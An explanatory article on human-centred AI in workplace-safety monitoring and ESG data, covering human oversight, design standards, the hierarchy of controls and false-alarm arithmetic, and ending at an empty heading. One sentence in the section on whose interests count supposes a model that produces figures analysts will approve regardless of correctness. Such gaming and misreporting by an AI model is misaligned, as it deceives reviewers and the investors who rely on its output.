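# Human-centred AI in workplace-safety and ESG decisions

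## What is human-centred AI, and which decisions are at issue?

Human-centred AI is the design and use of artificial intelligence (AI) to support people's abilities, interests and control. It is judged by how it affects the people who operate a system and anyone else whose work, pay or reputation depends on the output. An accurate system can fail to meet this standard, for example if it catches every mistake a worker makes but leaves the worker no say in how to do the job.

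The idea of human-centred AI predates the term. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (Pyae, 2025) traces it to early work on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and in particular to J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart, who wrote in the early 1960s about machines that would extend what people can do. Human-centred design added the method of starting from users' needs and revising the product with their feedback. Human-centred AI at work also draws on human factors and ergonomics, the discipline that fits tasks, equipment and organisations to human bodies and minds.

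These fields look for different things in human-centred AI. *What is critical for human-centered AI at work?* (Mazarakis, Bernhard-Skala and colleagues, 2023) compares five of them. Ergonomists attend to workload and to whether a person can control the machine, psychologists to autonomy and trust, and specialists in adult education to whether people keep learning on the job. The paper also notes a problem that ergonomists have had for decades: organisations apply the principles unevenly because the principles compete with productivity and cost-cutting.

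There is no agreed definition either. Pyae collected 81 definitions, drew out 78 attributes, cut the list to 26 and asked 120 AI professionals and other experts to rate each on a seven-point scale. "Human values" had the highest average, at 5.91. "Human control" averaged 5.38, and its ratings varied widely, which Pyae interprets as disagreement about how much oversight is best. The gap is only half a point, and Pyae recruited partly through social media, so the ranking deserves little weight. The disagreement about control is more interesting, because control is one of the two ideas that Schmager (2023), in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, found recurring in the literature. The other is augmentation, which means helping people do their work rather than replacing them.

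Policymakers took up both ideas. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes AI as "a tool that has to serve people" and says it should enhance their abilities. The Commission also backed the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which list human agency and oversight first among seven requirements. These principles still allow automation. *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2025) counts automation among the purposes a human-centred system may have, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that a system can be highly automated and still leave people firmly in control.

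### ESG information and the people who use it

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the three headings used by companies to report on their conduct and non-financial risks, and by outsiders to assess both. Greenhouse gas emissions fall under environmental, workplace injuries under social, and the make-up of the board under governance.

Companies publish the information, auditors may check it, data providers collect and standardise it, and rating providers turn it into grades or scores. Investors, banks and insurers then use the results to decide where to put money. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, reported in *Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Ratings and Data Products Providers* (2021) that some large asset owners also use ratings to check on the fund managers they hire. It cited an estimate of 160 rating and data providers worldwide, with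 a few global firms dominating the market. It also found little agreement on what the products were meant to measure. Auditors had the least settled role, as IOSCO was still hoping that common reporting standards would give them a framework.

An ESG rating is a score or opinion on a company's ESG characteristics or risks, produced by a set method. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), the method must also place companies or financial products on a defined scale. The regulation distinguishes an "ESG opinion", where an analyst is directly involved in the rating process, from an "ESG score", which a pre-set statistical or algorithmic model produces without substantial input from an analyst. Both count as ratings, so investors can receive a rating without anyone having assessed the particular company. The rules have applied since 2 July 2026, according to *ESG Ratings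 Regulation*, a notice from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA.

### Safety at work and the management of workers

Occupational safety and health is the prevention of injury and illness caused by work. It covers forklift collisions and falls as well as strained backs, exhaustion and stress.

*Artificial intelligence for worker management* (Reinhold, Järvis and colleagues, 2022), a report for the EU's workplace-safety agency, uses the newer term "AI-based worker management" for systems that gather data on workers, their workplace and their tasks, often in real time, and feed it to an AI model. The model makes decisions about workers or informs the people who do, usually employers and personnel managers and sometimes the workers themselves. Such systems draw up shifts, hand out tasks, or predict who is about to resign. In one of the report's examples, the British bank Barclays used software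 in some offices to track time at desks and tell staff when an algorithm classed their breaks as too long.

Safety and worker management overlap because the same sensors can warn of a hazard and time a worker's movements. Reinhold and colleagues see opportunities to improve safety, such as better hazard monitoring, but they found that employers adopt these systems mainly for productivity. The risks they list are faster work, less control over one's job and constant pressure, which can lead to muscle and joint disorders, anxiety or burnout. They draw on a review of 138 papers and on 22 expert interviews, and they warn that research on the effects is scarce and that many studies don't distinguish AI from simple rule-based software.

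### Two invented cases

In a hypothetical warehouse, cameras hang above the aisles where forklifts run, and everyone in those aisles must wear a high-visibility vest and a helmet. Software checks each person on camera and sends a still image to the shift supervisor's tablet when it detects no vest or no helmet. The supervisor then decides whether to speak to the worker, stop the forklifts, record a breach, or dismiss the alert. The site manager has already decided to install the cameras and must also decide whether recorded breaches will count in appraisals. If they do, the hazard-detection software is also a tool of AI-based worker management.

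The system affects the workers in view, who cannot opt out, as well as drivers and visitors. A wrong alert interrupts work and may lead to an undeserved warning. Failing to flag a missing vest can lead to a death, because a reversing driver may not notice the person behind.

The second case is an ESG data provider that uses a language model to read company reports. For each company, the model fills in a few hundred database fields, such as tonnes of greenhouse gas emitted, deaths at work, and the share of women on the board, and attaches a page reference to each figure. An analyst at the provider decides whether to accept each figure. Rating providers and fund managers buy the database and use it to make their own decisions.

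An error in ESG data does not injure anyone immediately. But if the model reads a figure in thousands of tonnes as tonnes, a heavy polluter's emissions look a thousand times lower, and every customer of the database receives the mistake. Investors may then put money into companies they did not mean to support, and savers bear part of the loss. An error in the other direction can deprive a company of investment it deserved. Such mistakes are easy to correct once somebody notices them. EU rules let a rated company see the data behind its rating and point out factual errors, though not challenge the method. However, a company has less reason to report an error that flatters it than one that makes it look worse than it is.

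The two reviewers also work under different conditions. The analyst can open the report at the right page and compare. The supervisor has a few seconds to judge a still image while running a shift, and the worker may have moved on by the time anyone walks over to look.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is an alert about a hazard or breach that does not exist. For example, the camera software flags a worker for not wearing a vest when a large carton is hiding the vest. A miss is a real hazard, breach or error that the system or the reviewer fails to flag. For example, a company mentions a contractor's death only in a footnote, the model enters zero deaths, and the analyst approves the entry.

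Reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. If 1,000 people walk through the forklift aisles in a week and 20 of them have no vest, software that catches 90% of the 20 will flag 18 and miss 2. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, it will raise 49 false alarms. Nearly three in four of the supervisor's alerts will then be wrong, even though the software is right about most people. The supplier can make the software more cautious about flagging people. If it then catches 80% and wrongly flags 1%, false alarms drop to about ten, but it misses four people without vests instead of two. Which setting is better depends on how serious an interruption is compared with an injury, and that is a judgement for people to make.

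Misses are also harder to discover. The supervisor receives the alerts and can dismiss the false ones, but gets no alert when the software fails to detect a missing vest. Unless someone reviews the footage that produced no alert, the misses stay unknown until there is an accident.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human review is a person's check of an individual output, before or after it takes effect. Human oversight is broader. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In 2019, the Commission named three ways to arrange oversight, and its labels are still used.

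A person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the example of software that proposes clinical trial participants for a researcher to review. A person on the loop lets the system run, watches it and steps in when needed. Their example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes the ones it cannot handle to a human. This works only if the software recognises those cases. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will, because even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for handing the case to a human.

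A person in command decides whether and how an organisation uses the system at all. The literature uses this term loosely. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe it as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but their example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects individual predictions, which makes the researcher a person in the loop. The distinction is useful because a supervisor who can dismiss any alert still has no power to take the camera down.

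| | Warehouse camera | ESG database |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The supervisor confirms each alert before it goes on a worker's record | The analyst approves each figure before customers see it |
| On the loop | A warning light comes on automatically; the supervisor watches and can switch it off or stop the forklifts | Figures go straight into the database; the analyst looks out for odd jumps and can withdraw an entry |
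| In command | The site manager decides whether to have cameras, where, and whether breaches count in appraisals | The head of data decides which fields the model may fill, and when to stop using it |

One organisation can use all three at once. Kandikatla and Radeljić would choose between the first two by risk, with a person in the loop where the stakes are medium or high and on the loop where they are low. That rule is hard to apply in the warehouse. When a forklift is reversing towards someone, the stakes are high, but nobody has time to approve a warning. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that review causes delay in emergencies. It seems more sensible to let the warning light come on automatically and to require the supervisor's approval for the entry on the worker's record, which can wait. This case fits better with the Commission's principle that the less oversight a person can exercise,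 the more testing the system needs beforehand.

In any arrangement, the person involved needs the power to change the outcome. The EDPS cautions that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes, partly because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias) and partly because the person may have no authority. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

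## What does the principle ask of a system's design?

Whether a reviewer can affect an outcome depends largely on other people's earlier choices about what the system measures, what it does without human approval, and who can change its settings. The principle therefore applies to designers and buyers before it applies to reviewers. Computer scientists and ergonomists have developed ways to meet it. Safety engineers have their own rule about which protections to rely on, and it sometimes leads to different design choices.

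### Automation and control as separate scales

Engineers long assumed that more automation meant less human control. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked systems on a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything unaided, at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the person. Shneiderman (2020) notes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that many textbooks, including one of his own, repeated the idea of a single scale, and that the car industry adopted it in its six levels of self-driving.

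Shneiderman replaces the single line from human control to automation with two axes, one for each, so that a system can score high on both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can tap the screen to refocus if the software has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it. In a lift, passengers choose the floor, software sends the cars where people need them and opens the doors only at a landing, and firefighters have an override.

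His fullest example is a device that gives pain relief after surgery, which he imagines in four versions:

- A simple drip delivers a fixed dose. It has little automation, and the patient has little control.
- A machine chooses the dose from sensor readings. It is highly automated, but no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels.
- The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. This gives the patient control, so the device must block overdoses, typically by refusing a new dose for six to ten minutes and capping the total over a few hours.
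- The patient squeezes the trigger, and software adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease. The device explains its limits, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps and reviews their records.

Shneiderman prefers the last version. Control improves the treatment here because the patient knows something that the machine cannot measure.

He does not want high human control everywhere. An airbag must inflate before anyone could approve it, so designers have to compensate for the lack of control with extensive testing and monitoring in use. He also warns of excess in both directions, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) labels over-automation and over-control. His example of too much automation is Boeing's 737 MAX. Its flight-control software depended on a single sensor, and the designers were so sure of the software that they left it out of the manual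 and did not train pilots to switch it off. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock (a device that blocks an action in unsafe conditions) would prevent. Aircraft, for example, have an interlock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the wheels are on the ground.

The framework is useful for thinking about a design, but it does not provide a way to measure one. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy, so two people could place the same system in different quadrants. His examples also suit the theory because the person controlling the device is the one it serves. The person holding the phone wants the photograph, and the patient squeezing the trigger for pain relief feels the pain. In the warehouse, the supervisor holds the tablet, but the worker is on camera. If the supplier gives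 the supervisor more settings to adjust, human control rises on Shneiderman's chart, but the worker has no more control than before.

### The design cycle in ISO 9241-210

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a method for finding out what people need before anyone builds or buys a system. The standard, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019), sets out four activities that a design team repeats until the result meets the requirements. ISO confirmed the standard as current in 2025.

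The team begins by studying the context of use, which means the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their physical and social surroundings. In the warehouse, it would spend time in the aisles on every shift. It might learn that large cartons hide vests from the camera, or that agency workers arrive without vests because the lockers are at the far end of the building. It might also learn that pickers (the workers who collect goods for orders) cut through the forklift aisles because their targets don't allow for the two extra minutes the pedestrian route takes. If so, the whole project could change, since a shorter pedestrian route may do more good than a camera.

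Next, the team writes down what the system must do for each group. Supervisors may need few enough alerts to handle while running a shift. Drivers may want a warning in the cab, where they can act on it. Pickers may want images deleted after a day unless somebody disputes an alert, whereas the employer may prefer to keep them for a year. The ISO standard includes a step for resolving such conflicts, so the team raises them before the cameras are installed.

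The team then produces designs, starting with cheap ones. A few printed stills are enough to find out whether a supervisor can tell a missing vest from a hidden one. Finally, the team evaluates the designs with users. Supervisors handle alerts during a real shift, pickers and drivers say what changed for them, and the team returns to an earlier step to act on the findings. ISO calls for this kind of evaluation again when the customer formally accepts the product, and for feedback from users once the system is running.

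ISO chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" because the standard also covers effects on people who are not users in the ordinary sense. Under the standard, designers should identify everyone a product can affect, directly or indirectly, including the picker who is on camera but never uses the tablet.

Now suppose the employer skips all this, buys a finished product and tells the supervisor to approve each alert. The supervisor can dismiss false alarms, which spares workers undeserved warnings, but cannot catch what the system misses, move a camera or shorten the walkway. Nobody has consulted the pickers. The supervisor only filters the system's output, after others have decided what it produces and why.

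Employers may often be in this position. *Smart digital monitoring systems for occupational safety and health* (Andriescu, Battaglini and colleagues, 2022), a report for the EU's workplace-safety agency, observes that new technology drives much of this market and that developers don't usually assess needs first. The products may therefore fit the workplace badly. From 182 documents and 29 interviews, the report concludes that overcoming the problems often takes a participatory approach suited to the particular workplace. A buyer can still do part of the cycle late, by studying the aisles before choosing a product and making the contract depend on a trial with workers. The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) similarly identifies seven parts of an AI system's life cycle where an organisation can consider workers' health and safety.

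### Removing the hazard before relying on behaviour

A team could follow ISO's cycle and still build a very usable vest detector in a place that needed a barrier. The standard does not cover health or safety in detail. For that, safety professionals use the hierarchy of controls, which ranks protective measures by how well they generally work. NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace-safety research, lists five levels in its *Hierarchy of Controls*. The warehouse examples below are invented.

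| Level | What the measure does | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Elimination | Removes the hazard | The site stops using forklifts where people walk |
| 2. Substitution | Replaces it with something safer | Slow, light pallet trucks replace the forklifts |
| 3. Engineering controls | Keep the hazard away from people | Barriers line the walkways; forklifts brake when they detect a person |
| 4. Administrative controls | Change how people work | Training, one-way traffic, set times for crossing |
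| 5. Personal protective equipment | Shields the worker | Vests and helmets |

The top three levels need little human action. The bottom two take continuous effort from workers and supervisors, and protective equipment helps only if people wear it correctly every time. NIOSH still sees a use for both, for instance while an employer puts a better control in place. It also says that elimination and substitution are hardest to introduce into an existing process and may be cheapest at the design stage, which is another reason to involve safety staff early.

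The warehouse camera checks whether people are wearing level 5 equipment, and it does so through a level 4 procedure. For it to prevent a collision, the software must notice the missing vest, the supervisor must look at the tablet, the worker must put a vest on, and the driver must then see it. An employer who installs the camera and leaves the aisles as they were has made a weak protection more consistent. That may be worth having, but it is a poor substitute for a barrier. (Whether such systems reduce injuries in practice is a matter for evidence, which the next section examines.)

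The same detector could also be connected to the forklift's brakes, which would make it part of an engineering control. A few weeks of detections could show where people and forklifts keep crossing paths, so that the site manager can move the walkway. Andriescu and colleagues describe combining data in this way so that safety managers can find where risks arise and act on them.

Digital products seem to cluster in the lower levels of the hierarchy. The 2024 literature review *Industry 4.0-Compliant Occupational Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Prevention* placed all the connected sensors and other digital measures it discussed in the bottom three levels. It covers prevention of only one lung disease, so it is limited evidence about other workplace hazards. But buyers can classify any product this way, and a Cambridge white paper, GIFIS (2026), reports that organisations are using the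 hierarchy to assess new safety technologies. According to the white paper, each level mainly changes the hazard itself, the likelihood of an accident, or the severity of the consequences.

Engineering controls can seem to conflict with human control. According to NIOSH, the best ones need minimal action from users and prevent them from interfering. Shneiderman's interlocks resolve most of this conflict, since a driver loses no worthwhile freedom when an interlock stops a forklift from hitting someone. The driver does need the kind of knowledge that Boeing's pilots lacked: that the automatic brake exists, what triggers it and how to move the truck if it jams.

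Monitoring can also be a hazard itself. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, reviewed 216 sources on how AI might harm workers. Of these, 99 dealt with stress and fatigue from more intense work, 93 with lost autonomy and voice, and 60 with improper monitoring, management or selection. These counts measure how often the sources discuss each hazard, not how serious it is. Schulte also drew up the 14 hazard categories before the review, which neither added nor dropped any. Still, the findings are reason enough for an employer to assess a monitoring camera for hazards as it would any other new equipment.

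The hierarchy of controls applies to that assessment too. A rule against using safety footage to time people's breaks is an administrative control, so it depends on every future manager obeying it. Software that warns the person in the aisle and stores no identifiable images removes the hazard of such misuse.

### Whose interests count?

These methods help a team build a better system, but they do not settle whom it should serve. AI alignment, a separate field that is easy to confuse with human-centred AI, does not settle this either. It concerns whether a model's objectives match what its developers or users intended. A vest detector can do precisely what the site manager wants and still make the pickers' jobs worse. Conversely, a well-designed review process may contain a badly aligned model, such as one that has learned to produce figures that analysts will approve, whether or not the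 figures are correct.

The site manager wants fewer accidents, but also steady output and a clean record. The picker wants to get home unhurt, and not to lose pay because a carton was in the way. An investor in the warehouse company wants safety figures that are true and comparable with those of other companies. These interests can conflict over a single alert. If recorded breaches reduce the manager's bonus, the manager gains by having genuine alerts dismissed. The worker concerned may be grateful, but the investor gets false figures. Under ISO's definitions, people who operate a system and people who use its output are both users, while anyone with a right or claim in it is a stakeholder. These definitions include all three people, but don't establish whose interests take priority.

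Published guidance on AI ethics contains little on workers' established rights. Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026) reports on an October 2026 working paper by Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. They cite a review of 245 sets of AI ethics guidelines, of which more than 60% discuss work but fewer than 20% mention the ILO or its standards. They also compared common principles of AI ethics, such as justice and autonomy, with the ILO's own. They found much in common, but no clear equivalent in AI ethics of the right to collective bargaining.

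The percentages should be read with some care. The underlying review, *Governing AI in the World of Work*, used language models to analyse the guidelines, and found that slightly more of them refer implicitly to the ILO's fundamental rights than name the organisation. A guideline can also protect workers without citing the ILO. Samaan, who co-wrote both papers, works at the ILO. The point about collective bargaining is stronger because it doesn't depend on counting mentions. A picker acting alone can dispute an alert, but has little hope of negotiating whether alerts should count in appraisals.

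Practice appears to be no better than the guidance. In 2026, the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH), a professional body for safety specialists, published a white paper, *The Digital Dilemma*. According to HSM's *IOSH demands action as tech outpaces worker protection*, the paper found that 60% of organisations fail to consult workers when they bring in digital tools, and 59% introduce them without any safety training. While 34% of businesses were speeding up their use of AI, only 26% were focusing on how technology might support safety, health and wellbeing. IOSH's members have a professional interest in such findings. But if the figures are even roughly right, most organisations leave out the user involvement that ISO expects throughout, even though EU law already obliges employers to consult workers on safety.

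*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) asks for more than consultation. It calls a technology pro-worker if it expands what workers can do and so raises the value of their skills. The paper gives three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics as examples. The first gives step-by-step instructions through a camera on a hard hat, so that an airline can hire untrained people and pay them less. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder problems. The third helps mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft. The paper calls only the third "unambiguously" pro-worker, because it prepares people for new tasks that hardly anyone performs yet, while the second may also help novices compete with experienced mechanics.

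They consider some surveillance far more harmful than ordinary automation. One of their examples is Teleperformance, a call-centre company that used cameras in the homes of staff in Colombia. Software logged people as idle if they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time. When it detected an infraction, such as eating at the desk, it sent managers a screenshot to review. This human review did not make the system less intrusive.

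Another comparison shows why it is hard to judge a product by its technology. Empowerment Companion is an assistant for cleaners that explains tasks and uses computer vision to check the finished work. Amazon Flex is an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little technically and attribute the contrast to intention. In their view, Empowerment Companion supports the worker's autonomy, while Amazon Flex appears to enforce central control. They say they cannot tell whether employers would eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

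They explain that when workers earn good wages because the firm depends on their knowledge, employers might be tempted to make them easier to replace, since this can increase the shareholders' portion even if total output falls. Surveillance might also tempt employers because it reduces the need to motivate people with pay or goodwill. Their remedies include formal ways for workers to influence how firms use AI, and safety rules that limit poorly tested systems, including intrusive monitoring.

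"Pro-worker" is a narrower test than "human-centred". A vest detector that saves a picker's life would not qualify, because it does not make the picker's skills more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss an AI search tool at the US patent office that finds earlier inventions in seconds instead of hours. The tool makes examiners' expertise more valuable if they use the time for deeper comparisons, but it just saves labour if all they do is process more applications. The test suits the ESG analyst better than the picker, because the analyst can likewise either approve several hundred figures an hour or find out why a company mentions a contractor's death only in a footnote.

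### Is the principle too vague to constrain an employer?

In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. He points out that expertise commands a high price partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability tends to lower the price of that capability. Education does this too, yet people don't consider universal schooling bad for workers. The effects are also hard to predict. For example, a teaching aid may increase the demand for skilled teachers or enable less skilled people to do the job. Gans would start by identifying what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution.

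Human-centred AI is more open to this criticism because Pyae collected 81 definitions of it. In *AI must be people-first to make work safer, IOSH warns*, Boocock (2026) reports IOSH's advice that organisations need to prioritise "human needs, transparency and responsible oversight". The site manager could agree with all of this, install the camera, count every alert against the workers and still call the result human-centred, since safety is a human need.

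Participation is one answer, because people can take part in a decision without first agreeing on a definition. The pickers know about the cartons and the long walkway, and they can say which uses of the footage they would accept. This works only if they have some leverage. Ofqual consulted an advisory group that could not change how it used its algorithm, and an employer can likewise hold a staff meeting that has no power over the decision. Consultation constrains the employer more if management has to answer objections in writing, and still more if management needs the workers' agreement. Workers may disagree with each other, for example if drivers want cameras that pickers oppose.

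The other answer is to measure. ISO defines effectiveness as the accuracy and completeness with which people achieve their goals, which a team can test. The standard also has a checklist to support claims of conformance. A completed checklist mostly shows that the team followed the process, however, and a careful process can still produce a bad system. So the tests should cover results as well, and the parties should agree on them before the system starts, when nobody yet knows which results will be embarrassing. For the two invented cases, an agreement might look like this:

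| To settle in advance | Warehouse camera | ESG database |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Pickers and drivers from every shift, including agency staff | Analysts, customers and some of the rated companies |
| How to look for misses | Someone walks past each camera without a vest while the forklifts are parked | A second analyst reads a random sample of reports without seeing the model's figures |
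| How to correct an error | The worker sees the image and can have a wrong entry deleted | The provider withdraws the figure and tells every customer |
| When to stop or redesign | Near-collisions have not fallen after six months, or the pace of work has risen | Errors in the sample exceed an agreed limit |

An employer could fail any of these tests, unlike a promise to put people first. The supervisor's workload and the layout of the alert screen need separate tests, and research on human review offers some guidance on both.

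Somebody outside the management line also has to see the results, which Shneiderman treats as part of the design. He wants systems to keep detailed records, as flight recorders do, so that internal boards can study failures and near misses, and independent bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers to oversee the arrangement. If an employer refuses to agree to any tests, none of this can compel them, so the objection holds and workers have to rely on the law or on collective bargaining.

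## How do automated workplace-safety systems work, and do they prevent injuries?

An automated workplace-safety system gathers data on people, machines or their surroundings, checks it against a rule or statistical model, and warns somebody when it finds a danger. Some use cameras, some use wearable sensors, and some search past accident records for signs of where the next accident may happen. Engineers have often measured how well these systems detect hazards, but there is far less evidence on whether they prevent injuries.

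### From camera image to safety record

Camera products often run on the security cameras a site already has. EU-OSHA's *Smart digital systems for improving workers’ safety and health*, a case study by the EU's workplace-safety agency, describes one from an Irish company with 40 employees. It can flag missing high-visibility clothing, speeding vehicles, and people who stray from the pedestrian route or enter a prohibited area. In the invented warehouse, such a system would work in six steps:

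1. The camera films the aisle and sends the software several pictures a second. The site manager has decided where the camera hangs, and therefore what it cannot see.
2. The software looks for people and vests in each picture. It is a neural network, a program that has learned from thousands of pictures in which people marked these things by hand. It gives each finding a score, such as 0.6 for "person without a vest". The supplier or the customer has chosen the score above which a finding counts.
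3. The software applies a rule. Nobody needs a vest in the canteen, so the rule might require the person to be in a forklift aisle for at least two seconds. Safety staff write the rules.
4. When a finding meets the rule, the software sends a still image to the supervisor's tablet. No person is involved in this step.
5. The supervisor looks at the image and decides what to do about it.
6. The software stores the event in a log. The supervisor decides whether it goes on the worker's record. The safety manager later looks through the log for patterns and decides whether to change the training or the aisles.

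People make decisions before the first alert and after it, but nobody checks what the software does in between. The early decisions have wider effects because a badly chosen score or rule causes errors until somebody changes it, while a supervisor who wrongly dismisses an alert gets one case wrong. EU-OSHA reports that one of the main barriers to using the Irish product well is working out which events to capture and how. Smaller firms may lack the safety and IT specialists to do this.

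The log can be more useful than the alerts. According to the case study, a British retailer revised its induction and training after seeing what the cameras recorded, and an Irish shipping group ran campaigns about its port cranes. These responses are sensible, but the case study gives no injury figures for either company. EU-OSHA says it collected little information from workplaces for the case studies that focus on developers, so the benefits it lists come largely from the developer.

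### Wearables and injury prediction

*Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety* (Huber, Anzengruber-Tanase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 research papers on systems that monitor or assist workers. The wearable systems measure bodily signals, the surrounding air and temperature, movement and posture, or location, and most combine several. One team built a T-shirt that records heart signals, breathing and movement under a work uniform. Another fitted miners' protective equipment with a gas sensor and a pulse sensor, linked by long-range radio.

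Software then processes the data much as it does a camera image. It compares each reading with a limit, or looks for a pattern it has learned to associate with fatigue or a fall, and warns the worker, a supervisor or both if it detects a problem. Huber and colleagues sort these functions by when they act. A preventive function warns a worker who is starting to tire, a reactive one signals a worker to leave an area where gas has built up, and a post-incident one calls for help after a fall.

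A wearable can let the worker at risk decide first how to respond. If a sensor on the sleeve vibrates when a picker reaches too high, the picker can change position without a supervisor knowing. *Exploring Human–AI Dynamics in Enhancing Workplace Health and Safety* (Fiegler-Rudol, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which this kind of vibration feedback significantly reduced harmful upper-arm postures. If the employer collects the readings centrally, however, the picker loses control over who sees them.

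Gas sensor readings are easier to trust than wristband readings because a gas sensor measures the danger directly. A wristband measures pulse and sweat, and software has to infer from them whether the wearer is stressed or tired. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Construction Safety* (2025), a review of 122 studies, reports 81.2% accuracy for a model that did this. At that rate, nearly one classification in five is wrong, and a worker sent home as "fatigued" may have little way to prove otherwise.

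Injury-prediction software works on a longer timescale. It uses records of past accidents, inspections and working conditions to find combinations of factors that tend to precede or accompany injuries, then ranks sites or tasks by risk. Fiegler-Rudol and colleagues describe studies that grouped accident reports in this way to find recurring failures in the wood industry and, in Arizona, hazards that tend to occur together. A safety manager uses the ranking to decide where to send inspectors or which machine to replace. The software can also rank individual workers, which makes it a tool of AI-based worker management. The employer then has to decide what, if anything, to do about a worker who is ranked as high-risk but has not had an accident.

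Many "predictive" models learn from accident reports to classify the type of accident or estimate how badly somebody was hurt. This helps a company sort thousands of reports, but accident reports alone don't show how often people did the same task safely. To estimate the chance of an injury next month, a model also needs data on shifts when nothing happened. Gaps in the accident records also skew the estimate, because unreported injuries make a dangerous task look safe.

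### How an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the warehouse software makes 10,000 observations in a week, each of one person walking through a forklift aisle. In 100 of them (1%), the person isn't wearing a vest. The software catches 95% of these breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 observations.

The supervisor then receives 95 true alerts and 198 false ones. Only 95 of the 293 alerts are right, or about 32%. The reason is that people with vests outnumber people without them by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the first group produces more alerts than a high success rate in the second. As a formula, if *p* is the share of observations with a real breach, *r* the share of breaches the software catches, and *f* the share of harmless observations it wrongly flags, then

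share of alerts that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The value *p*, called the base rate, depends on the workplace, so a supplier cannot promise a customer that a given share of alerts will be right. In the table, the software stays the same and only the base rate changes.

| Observations with a real breach | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |
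| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 200 | about 5% |

If pickers start wearing their vests more reliably, true alerts become rarer but false ones continue, so the supervisor has less reason to check the tablet. A trial in the first weeks, when breaches are common, will therefore make the alerts seem more reliable than they will be a year later.

If each alert takes 30 seconds to review, the supervisor in the 1% case spends nearly two and a half hours a week on alerts, including 99 minutes on people who were wearing a vest. A perfect reviewer would remove all 198 false alerts but would not see the five breaches that the software missed.

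Overall accuracy obscures all this. The software in the example classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 observations correctly, or 98%, but a system that never flagged anyone would classify 9,900 correctly, or 99%.

### What the detection studies measure

Much of the research on AI in workplace safety comes from construction, where, according to *Advancements in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Occupational Risk Prevention*, most studies use cameras. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Construction Safety* reports a mean average precision of 83.1% for one model that detects protective equipment and 92% for the same type of model on heavy machinery. This measure combines how many of the model's findings are right with how many of the objects it finds. A finding counts as right if the box drawn by the software overlaps sufficiently with one drawn by a person. Another model reached 95% precision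 and 77% recall, which means that 95% of its findings were right but it missed nearly a quarter of the real cases.

A model's precision in a test is a poor guide to its precision on a site, because precision depends on the base rate, or how often the thing it detects appears in the pictures. If half of the test pictures had contained what the second model detects, only about 16% of its alerts would be correct at a site where one picture in a hundred contained it.

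Test pictures also tend to be easier to analyse than images from a real workplace. The review lists poor light, dust and blocked views among the causes of worse performance. It also notes that models trained in one region, such as Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates, may perform worse elsewhere because the equipment looks different or the cameras are mounted at different angles. It concludes that most uses of AI in construction safety are still experiments or pilots. *Artificial Intelligence in Construction Health and Safety* (2026), which covers 148 articles, likewise finds rapid technical progress and "limited real-world validation".

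Even if a system detected every missing vest and every alert led somebody to put one on in time, it could prevent only the injuries that missing vests help cause. Suppose, for illustration, that forklifts hitting pedestrians cause 5% of a warehouse's injuries, and that a missing vest contributes to one in five of those. Getting everyone into a vest would then prevent at most 1% of injuries. That might still be worth doing, since such collisions can kill. But detecting missing vests doesn't prevent back strains, and an employer who counts vests may pay less attention to lifting. EU-OSHA warns that safety officers may concentrate on the risks that the system highlights and neglect the ones it doesn't capture.

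### What studies of injuries have found

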